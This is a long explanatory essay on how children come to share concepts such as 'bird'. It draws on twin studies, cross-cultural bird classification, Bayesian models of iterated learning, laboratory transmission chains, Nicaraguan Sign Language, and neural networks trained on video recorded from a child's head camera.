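Still, a shared-environment estimate of 60% makes it unlikely that genes alone explain why some two-year-olds know more words than others. But besides parents, "shared environment" covers an older brother, a grandmother who lives with the family, the neighbours' children and a playgroup that both twins attend. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Chinese Language and Reading Abilities* explains that friends whom only one twin has count as nonshared environment instead. So we can't tell from the estimate whether the twins learned their words from their mother or their brother.

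The results only partly support Harris. The influence of the home does shrink, as the theory predicts, but most of the difference is made up by a growing influence of genes. If separate groups of friends were replacing the home's influence, the last column should grow a great deal, but it grows only from about 10% to 20%, some of which is measurement error. Friends whom both twins share would not add to that column, though, because they count as shared environment.

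These percentages describe differences between children, so they also don't show where children get the word "bird", which nearly every English-speaking child learns. If all British parents taught the word equally well, the shared environment would explain none of the differences in who knew it, even though every child had learned it at home.

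## Do different societies agree about which animals are birds?

If children got their concepts only by copying other people, small mistakes would build up over the generations. Peoples who had been out of contact for thousands of years would then group animals very differently, just as they have different names for them. Anthropologists have tested this prediction by comparing peoples who can't have learned from each other.

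### Sorting unfamiliar birds

In *Categories and Cognitive Anthropology*, the anthropologist James Boster describes how he, Brent Berlin and J. P. O'Neill laid out bird specimens on long tables and asked Awajún and Wambis people, who belong to the Jívaro peoples of the Amazon, to name them. The participants often disagreed, and the researchers used these disagreements to score every pair of specimens by how much the names given to one overlapped with those given to the other, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical naming. The pairs that people mixed up tended to be those that scientists class as close relatives.

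The Awajún and Wambis had names for these birds, so in 1987 Boster tested people who did not. American students with no training in zoology or knowledge of South American birds sorted sets of 15 of the same specimens. One set contained passerines, or songbirds, such as thrushes and tanagers, and the other contained birds from other orders, such as hawks, toucans and woodpeckers. Boster's sorting method produces a complete branching tree showing which birds are most alike, with 14 forks for 15 birds.

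The students, the Awajún, the Wambis and the scientists agreed considerably, though less closely about songbirds than about other birds. Boster called his article "Agreement between Biological Classification Systems is Not Dependent on Cultural Transmission". That title slightly overstates the result, because the students had grown up with English words such as "hawk" and "woodpecker". They might have put two unfamiliar woodpeckers together because they had learned that category at home. But copying can't explain why the English category resembles the Awajún one.

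The results show that people agree about which birds belong together. Every specimen on the tables was a bird, so the study did not test whether people would separate birds from all other animals.

### Do names follow ancestry or appearance?

Berlin and his colleagues Breedlove and Raven had earlier drawn the opposite conclusion from much the same data. In 1966 they compared 200 plant names used by the Tzeltal Maya with scientific species. 34% of the names matched one species exactly, 41% covered more than one species, and 25% covered only part of one. They concluded that the two systems did not correspond in any predictable way.

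By 1973 they had changed their minds, mainly because they were counting different names. At first they had counted the narrowest categories, the equivalent of "sweet corn" and "popcorn", and now they counted the equivalent of "corn". They argued that people everywhere arrange living things in a few ranks. The rank with the most categories, which Berlin called generic, includes "robin" and "oak". Above it are about five to ten broad "life forms", such as "tree" and "bird".

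The anthropologist Roy Ellen objects that the patterns this approach produces tend to reflect the method as much as the data. The reversal over the Tzeltal plants makes that a serious worry. Boster's sorting experiment is useful partly because it doesn't depend on deciding which names belong to which rank.

*Perceptual Similarity and the Relationship Between Folk and Scientific Bird Classification* (Wilson and Kemp, 2024) compares bird names from three unrelated languages, Anindilyakwa (northern Australia), Tlingit (Alaska) and Zapotec (Mexico), with several ways of classifying birds. It uses categories at the level of "duck" or "pigeon".

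The first of the three scientific sources was a 1974 classification based mainly on birds' appearance and behaviour. The second was the 2023 edition of that classification, which took account of modern evidence about ancestry, and the third was an evolutionary tree. Wilson and Kemp used eleven body measurements, such as weight and beak length, as a stand-in for perceived similarity. These measurements leave out colour, so they capture only part of what a person sees.

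For each pair of species, a statistical model used one or more of these classifications to predict whether the two birds had the same name. Wilson and Kemp compared the models by a score called the Bayesian Information Criterion,

$$\text{BIC} = k \ln n - 2 \ln L,$$

where $L$ is the probability that the model gives to the actual data, $n$ is the number of observations and $k$ is the number of quantities the model has to estimate. A lower score is better, and the first term penalises a model for being complicated.

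| | Anindilyakwa | Tlingit | Zapotec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories that match the 1974 classification exactly | 55 of 77 | 76 of 86 | 51 of 68 |
| Score using the 1974 classification | 2,678 | 485 | 1,593 |
| Score using the 2023 classification | 2,774 | 528 | 1,604 |
| Score using body measurements | 2,984 | 609 | 1,938 |
| Score using the evolutionary tree | 3,085 | 686 | 2,060 |
| Score using the 1974 classification and body measurements | 2,396 | 439 | 1,478 |

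In each of the three languages, at least 70% of the categories match a scientific group exactly, even though the traditions have had little contact. But the evolutionary tree is the worst single guide to the names in all three, worse even than a set of eleven measurements that excludes colour.

The Anindilyakwa name *yukwurrijija*, for example, covers two kites, the little eagle and the black falcon. The 1974 classification puts all four in one order, but the 2023 edition doesn't. With the 1974 classification alone, the model gives a probability of 0.39 that the little eagle and one of the kites share a name. Adding the measurements raises this to 0.66 because the two birds have a similar build.

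Wilson and Kemp conclude that traditional names resemble the older scientific categories largely because Western scientists saw the same features in animals as everyone else. The resemblance has weakened as scientists have come to rely on genetic evidence, which isn't visible to the eye.

The weakening is less certain than the scores make it look. When the researchers compared the two editions category by category, only 15 of the 231 categories fitted one edition better than the other, and the overall difference was not statistically reliable. The scores also treat every pair of species as a separate observation. The 190 Anindilyakwa species make 17,955 pairs, but each species is in 189 of them, so one oddly named bird can affect many pairs. The finding that appearance adds something is more secure, because the improvement is large in all three languages.

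### Bats, insects and cassowaries

People agree much less about what counts as a bird. Anindilyakwa has no word for birds as a whole. Its speakers group birds with bats and most kinds of insects in a category called *wurrajija*, "winged creatures and others". The Itza' Maya of Guatemala have a word closer to "bird", *ch'iich'*, but *Generic Species and Basic Levels* (Atran, Estin and colleagues, 1997) translates it as "birds including bats".

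These are differences in names, so an Anindilyakwa speaker may still think that a duck has more in common with an owl than with a moth. But a child who learns *ch'iich'* has to include bats to use the word as her neighbours do.

Boster points out that people name few of the broad categories they could. Suppose a language has 512 names at the level of "duck" or "oak". A tree that joins them through two-way forks has 511 forks, and each fork is a broader category that could have a name. Yet languages typically have no more than ten names for life forms, such as "bird" or "tree". Two peoples could therefore see the same resemblances and still name different broad categories.

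The Karam, who live in the highlands of New Guinea, don't consider the cassowary a bird, though zoologists do. In a 1967 article, the anthropologist Ralph Bulmer attributed this mainly to the cassowary's special relationship with people, rather than to its great size, hairlike feathers and wings too small to fly with. In the forest, the Karam called cassowaries their brothers and cousins.

The essay *50 words for snow 2 or the economics of cultural categories* uses this case to argue that a category can survive because it fits the natural environment, the social environment or both. According to the essay, Karam social norms override the natural grouping.

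The cassowary alone can't show whether appearance or kinship matters more, because a bird that looks so little like other birds may also be the most likely to acquire a special place in people's beliefs. It would help to know how peoples who don't regard cassowaries as relatives classify them. If Bulmer is right, though, Karam children can't find this boundary just by looking at animals, because somebody has to tell them that cassowaries are kin.

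There is some evidence that the words children hear can affect where they draw a boundary. In *Relations*, Medin, ojalehto and colleagues (2014) compared children in Chicago and Jakarta. English speakers sometimes use "animal" to include people ("animals have babies") and sometimes to exclude them ("don't eat like an animal"). The Indonesian word always excludes people. When 6- and 9-year-olds sorted pictures of people, animals and plants, the English-speaking children were more likely to put people and animals together.

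Chicago and Jakarta differ in more than language, but a general difference in knowledge of biology wouldn't easily explain the children's answers. On another question, the English-speaking children in Chicago were less likely than the Indonesian children to say that plants are alive, although they were more likely to know that plants grow and die. Medin and colleagues had predicted this. They think English-speaking children need a word for people and animals together, find "animal" confusing, and wrongly settle on "alive".

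### Is a vulture a "vulture" or a "bird"?

For Rosch's American students, the basic level was "tree" rather than "oak". Berlin and his colleagues, working mainly with people who farm or forage, found that categories such as "oak" and "robin" stood out most. Medin and Waxman, in *Conceptual organization*, suggest three reasons for the disagreement. The students may know less about nature, they may have fewer kinds of plants and animals around them, or the researchers may have measured different things, since Berlin relied heavily on names and Rosch more on how people perceive and recognise things.

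In *Does rank have its privilege?*, Coley, Medin and Atran (1997) measured how far people extend a new fact, which neither had done. For example, if people learn that downy woodpeckers have a certain enzyme, do they think that all woodpeckers, all birds or all animals have it? Confidence should drop sharply once the question goes beyond the level that people find most informative. For both students and Itza' Maya elders, it dropped most between "woodpecker" and "bird". If "bird" were the most informative level for students, they should have been fairly willing to extend the fact to all birds.

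Atran and colleagues found the same pattern with 12 Itza' and 21 people raised in Michigan. They asked the Itza' questions such as whether all other birds would be susceptible to a blood disease if all black vultures were. The Michigan participants answered similar questions about proteins, enzymes and diseases. Some questions were about a category no broader than "vulture", and others were about one as broad as "bird" or "animal". This difference accounted for 37% of the variation in answers among the Itza' and 20% among the Michigan participants.

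A smaller difference between the groups appeared at the step from "bird" or "tree" up to "animal" or "plant", which accounted for another 7% of the variation in Michigan but only 2% among the Itza'. So the Americans did give "bird" some extra weight, though less than they gave "eagle".

The American result is surprising because many Americans know little about particular kinds. Boster describes research by John Gatewood in which students knew that maples, oaks and elms were trees but often couldn't identify one. Atran and colleagues think people everywhere assume that each such kind has a hidden nature that explains what its members have in common. They also think this assumption doesn't come from experience.

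The wording of the questions may have encouraged this answer. "Bald eagle" contains the word "eagle" but not the word "bird", and the Itza' name for the black vulture, *b'ox ch'om*, contains the word for "vulture", so someone who knew nothing about either animal could have been guided by its name. Atran and colleagues accept that a name can signal which level matters, but argue that it can't explain why people expect members of a group to share hidden properties. This is a reasonable reply, but other people would still play a large part in teaching a child which groups to expect this of.

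The level people favour therefore depends on the task. The Itza' and the Americans favour the same level when they guess about hidden properties, but this doesn't show that they would use the same level to name a bird they had just seen. Medin and Waxman mention early observations that children in Chiapas, Mexico, may prefer to name plants at a different level from children in Berkeley. A child in a Maya village might similarly learn the word for "vulture" before the word for "bird".

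### Birdwatchers and the Itza'

A difference between Itza' elders and American students could come from their cultures or from how much they know about birds. Atran, Medin and Coley later added American bird experts, which helped to separate these explanations. All three groups sorted North American and Central American birds in broadly similar ways, but the American experts were closer to the Itza' than to the American novices. So knowledge of birds can matter more than a shared culture. Students, who take part in many experiments on concepts, may therefore be poor guides to how people generally think about birds.

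The groups differed more when they reasoned about the birds. Students relied on similarity. For example, if sparrows have a disease, students think robins are more likely to catch it than pheasants are, because robins are more like sparrows. The Itza' may agree about the robins but give a different reason, such as an insect that both birds eat and that could carry the disease. The experts used both kinds of reasoning. Expertise did not remove every difference, since the Americans and the Itza' reasoned differently about songbirds, which have different roles in the two cultures.

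People can have accurate knowledge of birds without scientific training. *Aguaruna Knowledge of Bird Foraging Ecology* reports that what the Awajún (also called Aguaruna) know about the diets of five families of birds, including parrots and toucans, closely matches scientific findings. The Awajún use this knowledge to find birds when they hunt. An American student has little reason to learn which fruit a toucan eats, so the student and an Awajún hunter can group toucans in the same way but know very different things about them.

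Seeing many birds may not be enough to make someone an expert. Tanaka (2005) gave people equal numbers of training trials with owls and wading birds, but taught them to tell the species apart for one type of bird and only to recognise the family for the other. Learning the species made people better at telling apart new pictures and even new species. A child whose parents call every bird in the garden a "bird" may therefore learn less about the differences than one who hears "wren" and "robin", even if both see the same birds.

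### Why agreement has two explanations

Medin and Waxman explain that Berlin attributes the agreement between peoples to structure in nature, while Atran attributes it to the human mind, which may include innate structure.

Both explanations predict agreement, so finding it doesn't show which is right. If each gives a probability of 0.9 that the Awajún and American students will sort birds alike, then by Bayes' rule the experiment doesn't change the odds between the two explanations. The result counts only against theories that made agreement unlikely, such as the theory that each people's groupings come purely from copying.

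Comparing how the same people classify different birds can help separate the influence of the birds from that of people's minds. Boster's groups agreed less about songbirds, a large order that diversified more recently than the others and has fewer clear gaps between its members. If people agreed only because their minds are alike, we would not expect this difference, so the birds must matter too. Boster also found that students' ratings of how typical a bird is depended more on how many related species it has than on how often they saw it or read about it. The structure of the bird family tree seems to have affected even the judgments of people who had never studied it.

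Roy D'Andrade questioned whether people who sort animals into the same groups must think alike. If three people compare a gull, a jay and a cardinal, one might notice the gull's webbed feet, another its long beak and the third its lack of a crest, yet all three would decide that the gull is the odd one out. When features go together this closely, people with quite different minds would produce the same groups.

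Boster and D'Andrade therefore used 16 measurements of size and colour to work out which features each group had relied on. The Awajún, the Wambis, the students and the scientists had all relied on the same features, which were different for songbirds than for other birds. So their minds do seem to work alike. But this doesn't require innate knowledge of birds, since a general ability to notice whichever features are most informative would have the same effect.

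Wilson and Kemp's results don't settle the question either. They show that people's groupings match appearance more closely than ancestry, but the similar build of a kite and a little eagle is as real as their ancestry. The groupings also depend on human senses. Many birds have ultraviolet markings that humans can't see, and no society would group birds by those without instruments.

The other approach is to test different kinds of minds on the same birds. In Roberts and Mazmanian's experiments, pigeons and monkeys found it easier to learn to pick out kingfishers than to pick out birds in general. Different peoples also agree most about categories roughly as specific as "kingfisher". Such groups may be distinct enough for many kinds of mind to find, whereas the category "bird" may depend more on human minds or on what people tell each other.

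## What happens to a concept as it passes from parent to child or between peers?

An Itza' child learns to count bats as birds from people who once learned it themselves. Researchers call this iterated learning, a chain in which each learner learns from what the previous one says or does. Over many generations, a category might stay as the first teacher had it, drift at random or move in a particular direction.

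Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analyzed chains of learners who follow Bayes' rule and share the same priors. Each learner hears evidence from the previous one, calculates the posterior probability of each hypothesis (its probability given the evidence), and picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. Further down the chain, the chance that a learner holds a given hypothesis approaches its prior probability, whatever the first teacher believed.

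### A family that calls bats birds

Suppose "bird" has only two possible meanings, one that excludes bats and one that includes them. Every child gives the first a prior of 0.7 and the second a prior of 0.3. Speakers sometimes make mistakes, so someone whose "bird" includes bats calls a bat a bird with probability 0.9, and someone whose "bird" excludes them does so with probability 0.1. Each child hears one remark about a bat, settles on a meaning, and grows up to make one remark about a bat to the next child.

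If a child hears someone call a bat a bird, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{includes} \mid \text{“bird”}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.27}{0.34} \approx 0.79.$$

If she hears that it isn't a bird, the probability is $0.03/0.66 \approx 0.05$.

The first speaker includes bats, so the first child hears "bird" with probability 0.9 and "not a bird" with probability 0.1. Her chance of including bats is therefore $0.9 \times 0.79 + 0.1 \times 0.05 \approx 0.72$. A child whose teacher excludes bats has a chance of only $0.1 \times 0.79 + 0.9 \times 0.05 \approx 0.12$. If $p_n$ is the probability that the $n$-th child includes bats, then

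$$p_{n+1} = 0.72\,p_n + 0.12\,(1 - p_n).$$

The second child's probability of including bats is $0.72 \times 0.72 + 0.12 \times 0.28 \approx 0.55$. The probability falls to 0.45 for the third child and 0.39 for the fourth, and eventually approaches the prior, 0.30. If the first speaker excludes bats, the probability is 0.12 for the first child, 0.19 for the second and 0.24 for the third, and it approaches the same prior.

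To see why it stops there, imagine many such families, 30% of which include bats. Of all their remarks about bats, 34% will be "bird" ($0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1$). Of the children who hear "bird", 79% include bats, which is 27% of all children. Another 3% include them despite hearing "not a bird". That makes 30% again. The same calculation works for any number of hypotheses $h$ and any evidence $d$, because

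$$\sum_d P(h \mid d)\,P(d) = P(h).$$

Griffiths and Kalish's intuitive explanation is that the first teacher's remark is a single piece of evidence whose effect fades, while the prior influences every learner in the chain. Convergence does require some chance that the meaning will change. If speakers never made mistakes about bats, each family would keep its first meaning for ever.

### Other ways of learning about bats

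Griffiths and Kalish also considered learners who always choose the most likely hypothesis. In the bat example, such a child believes whatever she hears, since 0.79 is above one half and 0.05 is below it. The table shows this case and others, all starting from speakers who include bats. In the last two rows, each child hears one remark from each of several people in a large community and reasons as if one person had made them all.

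| How children learn | First generation | Second | Third | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One remark, choosing in proportion | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Three remarks from one teacher, choosing in proportion | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| One remark, choosing the likeliest | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Two teachers, choosing in proportion | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Five teachers, choosing in proportion | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

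Hearing more remarks from one teacher slows the change but doesn't affect where it ends. With one remark, the probability falls below 0.40 by the fourth child; with three, it takes until the seventeenth. Children hear people call robins birds thousands of times but may seldom hear anyone mention a bat, so we should expect their priors to matter more for borderline cases like bats than for typical birds like robins.

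When children choose the most likely meaning, the exact prior no longer matters. The chain would settle at 0.50 even if the prior for including bats were 0.2 or 0.4. But suppose half of all remarks are about robins, which fit both meanings. A child who hears one of these relies on her prior and excludes bats. The chain then settles at 0.08, even with a prior of 0.4 for including bats. So a slight preference can lead almost everyone to exclude bats. Transmission can turn weak biases into strong universals, which *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals* describes as the central result of work by Simon Kirby and colleagues. A boundary that nearly everyone shares is therefore poor evidence that children are strongly predisposed to draw it.

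Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, studied how transmission works in populations. In the bat example, when each child has two teachers, the community's rate of including bats falls below the prior. When the teachers disagree, their remarks cancel out and the child relies on her prior, which favors excluding bats. With five teachers, the majority usually outweighs the exceptions. A community that starts by including bats continues to include them, while in one that starts by excluding them, the rate stays at about 0.01. The outcome then depends heavily on where the community started and no longer reveals the prior.

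The five-teacher case looks more like real societies than the simple chain does. The simple chain predicts that about three in ten families in every society include bats in the category, but Itza' speakers generally include them in *ch'iich'* and most English speakers exclude them from "bird". The field studies also found that children hear about animals from many people.

### What goes into a prior

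Griffiths and Kalish's prior includes everything that makes a hypothesis easy or hard to adopt, such as limited memory, general habits of learning, and knowledge from other sources. They therefore warn against reading the theorem as saying that culture always returns to what is innate.

For example, suppose every child in the chain also sees bats up close, and seeing their fur triples the odds that she excludes them from "bird", from 7:3 to 21:3. In the long run, one child in eight then includes bats, instead of three in ten. This result depends on what bats are like as well as on how the children think. So even a perfect measurement of where such chains end would not show whether different peoples agree about birds because of nature or because of how people think.

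### Chains in the laboratory

*Revealing Priors on Category Structures Through Iterated Learning* (Griffiths, Christian and Kalish, 2006) tested the theorem with drawings of amoebae. Each amoeba's nucleus was round or square, black or white, and large or small, which gives eight kinds of amoeba. A "species" consisted of four of these kinds, so there were 70 possible species. Only six of them can be defined by a single feature, such as a round nucleus. Others combine a rule with an exception, or need all three features.

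Each participant saw two members of a species and chose one of the 15 possible species that contained both. A computer then drew two members from the chosen species and used them as the examples in a later trial, and so on for ten rounds. Six of these chains ran side by side, each starting from a different type of species.

All six ended with similar results. The researchers estimated that people gave the single-feature species a combined prior of 0.69, although a random choice among the 70 would pick one only 9% of the time. In a second experiment, participants saw three examples each time, which left only five possible species. The chains changed more slowly, as the theorem predicts, and had not fully converged after ten rounds.

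The researchers' model matched the proportions of each type of species almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.997 in the first experiment. The fit was this close partly because they estimated the priors from the same people's choices. They also left out 48 of the 117 participants in that experiment because they seemed to be answering at random. Each chain took place within one person, so nobody learned from anyone else.

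*Nonparametric Hierarchical Bayesian Models of Categorization* (Canini, 2011) describes a much larger experiment, with 1,440 people in 96 chains of 15. Each person learned how 32 shapes were divided into two categories, then sorted all 64 shapes in the set. The next person learned from those answers. The experiment used four sets of shapes, and the chains for each set started from four different ways of dividing it.

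For circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line inside them, most chains reached a simple division by size or by angle. With rectangles, people tended to separate tall ones from wide ones, or squarish ones from long ones. They divided irregular blobs in more complicated ways, sometimes with no obvious pattern. A statistical model needed an average of 1.6 clusters to describe a category of circles, but 4.9 for one type of blob. The complexity of the final categories depended heavily on what people were sorting and little on the starting point, so there is probably no single human preference for simple categories that applies equally to circles, blobs and birds.

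Canini's chains couldn't have lost the distinction between the two categories, because the researchers replaced anyone who put more than twice as many shapes in one category as in the other. They replaced 445 people for this reason. Without this rule, some chains might have ended with nearly every shape in one category.

Similar chains have moved towards common human patterns in other tasks. Kalish (2007) reports an experiment in which people learned how one quantity depends on another. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) notes that their answers settled on a rising straight line within four generations, whatever the first person had learned. *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* reports that colour words passed along laboratory chains came to resemble the colour vocabularies of real languages. Colours are a closer parallel to birds than amoebae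 are, because we know how different peoples divide them up. But the participants were adults who already knew the colour words of their own language.

### Different people, different priors

The theorem assumes that everyone has the same prior, but people in real families don't. Ferdinand and Perfors (2020), in *The evolution of category systems within and between learners*, tested whether this difference matters by comparing chains of different people with chains in which one person unknowingly relearned their own answers. Participants learned which of two made-up names went with each of ten seashells, ranging from dark to light grey. The names were assigned at random at first. Each chain ran until two successive rounds of answers were identical, with a limit of eight rounds for people relearning their own answers.

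The simplest way to use both names is to give one to the darker shells and the other to the lighter ones. Among the chains that settled within eight rounds, 34 of the 40 made up of different people ended this way, compared with 44 of the 79 in which one person learned from themselves. In a second experiment, with shells ranging from blue to purple, the figures were 36 of 42 and 49 of 74. Most of the other single-person chains ended with a more complicated division, such as one name for the middle shades and another for both ends.

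Ferdinand and Perfors think that a person can keep an unusual category they invented, but that it is lost once the next person finds it hard to learn, so only categories that everyone finds easy are passed down the whole chain. They mention that when baboons copied patterns of squares, chains of different animals also produced more regular patterns than one animal copying itself. But someone who relearns their own answers also remembers earlier rounds, gets more practice and may grow tired, so differing priors may not fully explain the results.

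When learners have different priors, the chain needn't settle at their average either. Suppose one child in ten in the bat example rules out that a bat could be a bird, while the rest have the usual prior of 0.3. The average prior is 0.27, but the chain settles at 0.23. This happens because a stubborn child ignores her teacher but still influences the child she teaches. *When extremists win* reports this kind of distortion, in which learners with the strongest biases have disproportionate influence.

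This simplification could destroy a useful distinction. In Ferdinand and Perfors's second experiment, five of the 42 chains of different people ended with one name for all the shells. Nobody in these chains needed to tell anyone which shell they meant, but children talking to each other do need to make this kind of thing clear. A girl who calls both the toy duck and the toy dog "animal" will sometimes be handed the wrong one.

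### Fifty strangers and a crab

Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola (2021), in *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*, studied how people create categories when they need to understand each other. They made a series of 1,500 shapes, each slightly different from the last, with no natural breaks, and recruited 1,480 English speakers in the United States to play an online game. In each round, two players saw the same three shapes. One typed a label of up to six letters for one of the shapes, and the other guessed which shape it referred to. Both earned ten cents for a correct guess and lost one cent for a mistake. No one saw the same shape twice, so any player who reused a label was grouping different shapes together.

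Some people played with the same partner throughout, and others belonged to groups of up to 50 in which partners changed every round. After at least 100 rounds, separate pairs shared only 6% of their labels. Separate groups of 50 had an average overlap of 50%, meaning that half of all the labels used in either of two groups were used in both. The researchers also found no reliable difference in how these groups divided up the shapes.

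Large groups can settle on similar labels, even though they invent more of them, because a label that many people would think of is likely to have several supporters in any large group. Suppose three people in ten would spontaneously call a certain shape a "crab", and the rest would each think of a different word. In about half of all pairs, neither player would say "crab" ($0.7^2 = 0.49$). In a group of 50, about 15 people would say it, while every other word would have one supporter, so "crab" would have a good chance of spreading. The researchers found that labels such as "crab" and "bunny" did tend to take over in large groups and often failed in pairs.

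The researchers tested whether "crab" won because it suited the shape or because more people started with it. They filled 37% of the places in each of six groups of 24 with players trained to use "sumo" for the shapes that others tended to call crabs. "Sumo" won in all six groups. So a popular word can beat one that describes the shape better, at least when more than a third of the group uses it.

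That is strong evidence about names but weaker evidence about concepts. The trained players used "sumo" for the same shapes that others would have called crabs, so they changed the name without having to move the category's boundary. The game also doesn't show why so many people saw a crab. They all spoke English, lived in the same country, and presumably had similar eyes and had seen similar crabs. A large group can amplify a preference that many of its members already share, but something has to give them the preference, and the brain is an obvious candidate. The experiment therefore doesn't justify the claim "It's Not in the Brain", which appears in the headline of the Annenberg School for Communication's report on the study, *Why Independent Cultures Think Alike When It Comes to Categories*.

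The result suggests how peers could bring a child's use of the word "bird" into line with everyone else's. Twins who mostly talk to each other might keep calling bats "birds" for years. In a playground with 50 children, they would meet many who don't call bats that. Unlike the players, though, those children would mostly be repeating a category they had learned from adults.

### A language made at school

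Deaf children in Nicaragua had no established sign language to copy. They lived largely isolated from each other until the government opened a school for them in 1977, according to Scientific American's *In Nicaragua, a Language Is Born*. Their teachers didn't know sign language and tried to get them to speak (Medical Xpress, 2009). Nicaraguan Sign Language Projects' *Origin of Nicaraguan Sign Language* adds that teachers even forbade gesturing in class, so the children signed to each other at break and on the bus.

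Several hundred children came together in Managua, and within a few years they had the beginnings of Nicaraguan Sign Language. They built it by combining gestures they had used at home and adding to them (Yong, 2010, *New Nicaraguan sign language shows how language affects thought*). Later groups of children learned the language from earlier ones and introduced features that the first version lacked. The psychologists Ann Senghas and Marie Coppola concluded that groups of children aged ten and under can create a language as well as learn one (quoted in Bower, *Deaf kids establish own sign language*).

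Adults did contribute some gestures. Coppola noticed that hearing Nicaraguans often gesture as they speak, and that many of their gestures, such as those for eating, have a consistent form. Deaf children pick these up and invent others. But the adults had no sign language to pass on, so the children can't have copied the whole language from them. This is the clearest case of children getting a shared set of names from each other.

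This case doesn't clearly show children getting concepts from each other. A child who already had a gesture for eating at home had a concept to go with it, and on the bus she gained people who would understand her. The American and Chinese home signers made general statements about animals without any such community. But meeting other deaf children may have changed some concepts, since people who need to agree on a sign may also have to agree on what it covers, such as whether an owl and a chicken share one sign.

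The children at the school were peers, but each year's new pupils also learned from the older ones. This combination of peer contact and transmission to new learners may matter for categories as well as grammar. Ferdinand and Perfors cite work by Silvey, Kirby and Smith (2019), who found that communication made people's categories more structured and more alike only when combined with transmission from one learner to the next.

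The reports on Nicaraguan Sign Language cover how the language developed, but not whether its first users agreed on which animals are birds. Coppola has also worked with home signers, deaf Nicaraguans who never learned the language and still use their own signs with family and neighbours. If home signers sorted bats, penguins and robins the same way as people who grew up with the shared language, that would suggest that those people had learned the sign for "bird" from other children, but little of the category. If users of the shared language agreed with each other more closely than home signers did, children might have worked out the category's boundary together.

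## Can a neural network learn such concepts from what one child sees and hears?

Researchers can't raise a child away from other people to see which categories she would form alone, but they can train a neural network on what a child sees, with or without what people say to her, and check which categories it learns. If a network with no built-in knowledge of animals learns to group birds together, a learner doesn't need an innate category of birds to form one, though children might still do it some other way. We would learn less from a failure, since a better network or one trained on more video might succeed.

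Most of this work uses SAYCam, a collection of video from cameras that three children, known as S, A and Y, wore on their heads. They wore the cameras for an hour or two a week, starting at six to eight months and ending at about two to two and a half years. The video totals roughly 40 days of waking life.

### Video without words

Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, trained separate networks on each child's video, without the sound. Their best results came from DINO, a self-supervised method that makes altered copies of a frame, for example by cropping it in different ways or changing its colours, and adjusts the network until it gives similar outputs for all of them. DINO also keeps the network from giving the same output for every picture. One copy of a frame might show a pigeon's head and another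 the whole pigeon with some grass, and the network has to find something they share without being given the label "pigeon".

The researchers then froze each network and used labelled pictures to train a simple classifier on its outputs. On nine tests, such as recognising objects and places, the networks trained on a single child's video did 65% to 70% as well as one trained in the same way on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs. An untrained network reached 19%.

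Orhan and Lake tested how the network trained on child S grouped things by showing it photographs from ImageNet's 1,000 classes and averaging its outputs for each class. On a map of these averages, different kinds of birds tended to lie close together, as did dogs, reptiles and vehicles. An untrained network showed much weaker grouping or none. The trained network therefore had something like a grouping of birds, although it had never received a label and S had presumably never seen most of those species.

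But averages don't show mistakes on individual photographs. The networks trained on children's video were also more sensitive to backgrounds than the one trained on ImageNet, and birds often appear against sky or branches, so backgrounds may account for some of the grouping. The networks also represented objects only roughly. When Orhan and Lake gave a related network the top half of a picture of a dog to complete, it produced unconvincing legs.

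### Matching words with pictures

An earlier experiment had included parents' words. In *A Computational Model of Early Word Learning*, Tsutsui, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) recorded 34 toddlers playing with their parents and 24 toys. The parents named a toy 1,459 times, and the researchers trained a network on what the toddler saw during the three seconds after each naming began. The network identified 39% of new pictures of the toys when trained only on moments when the toddler kept looking at the named toy, but 8% when trained on the same number of moments when the toddler was looking steadily at a different toy. Guessing would have given 4%.

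That network had already learned to recognise objects from ImageNet, and the researchers had picked out the toy's name from each sentence. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) removed both aids in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*. They used 61 hours of video from child S, about 1% of his waking hours between 6 and 25 months, which gave them 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances addressed to him.

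Their model consists of two networks. One turns a frame into a list of numbers $v$, and the other turns an utterance into a list $u$ of the same length. Training brings the two lists closer together if the frame and the utterance occurred at the same time, and pushes them apart if they didn't. For frame $i$, it reduces the quantity

$$L_i = -\ln \frac{e^{\,v_i \cdot u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\,v_i \cdot u_j/\tau}},$$

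where $v_i \cdot u_j$ measures how similar frame $i$ is to utterance $j$, and $\tau$ is a fixed number that controls how much small differences count. A matching formula starts from the utterance and compares it with all the frames.

Suppose a frame shows a pigeon while a parent says "look at the bird". The frame's similarity to that utterance, divided by $\tau$, is 2, compared with 1 for "where's your ball?" and 0 for "time for bed". The fraction is then $e^2/(e^2 + e + 1) \approx 0.67$, and $L_i$ is about 0.41. If training raises the first score to 3, the fraction rises to 0.84 and $L_i$ falls to 0.17. Over many examples, the network links "bird" to birds because the word occurs more often with them, whereas "look at the" occurs with all sorts of frames.

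The test resembles those psychologists give to infants. The network gets a word and four pictures, and its answer is the picture most similar to the word. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Vong and colleagues compared the network with CLIP, which was trained by a similar method on 400 million captioned pictures from the web.

| Network | 22 categories, in frames from the child's video | 64 categories, in photographs on a white background |
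|---|---|---|
| Trained on the child's video and speech | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| Same, but with the utterances shuffled among the frames | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| CLIP | 66.7% | 99.4% |

When the utterances were shuffled, the network did no better than chance, so it had learned the names from which words and sights occurred together. It did nearly as well as CLIP in the child's own surroundings. It did much worse with unfamiliar photographs, where it was right more than half the time on only 16 of the 64 words, even though all of them, including "bird", had occurred in the speech it learned from. Some of the words were rare, with "tricycle" occurring in just three training examples.

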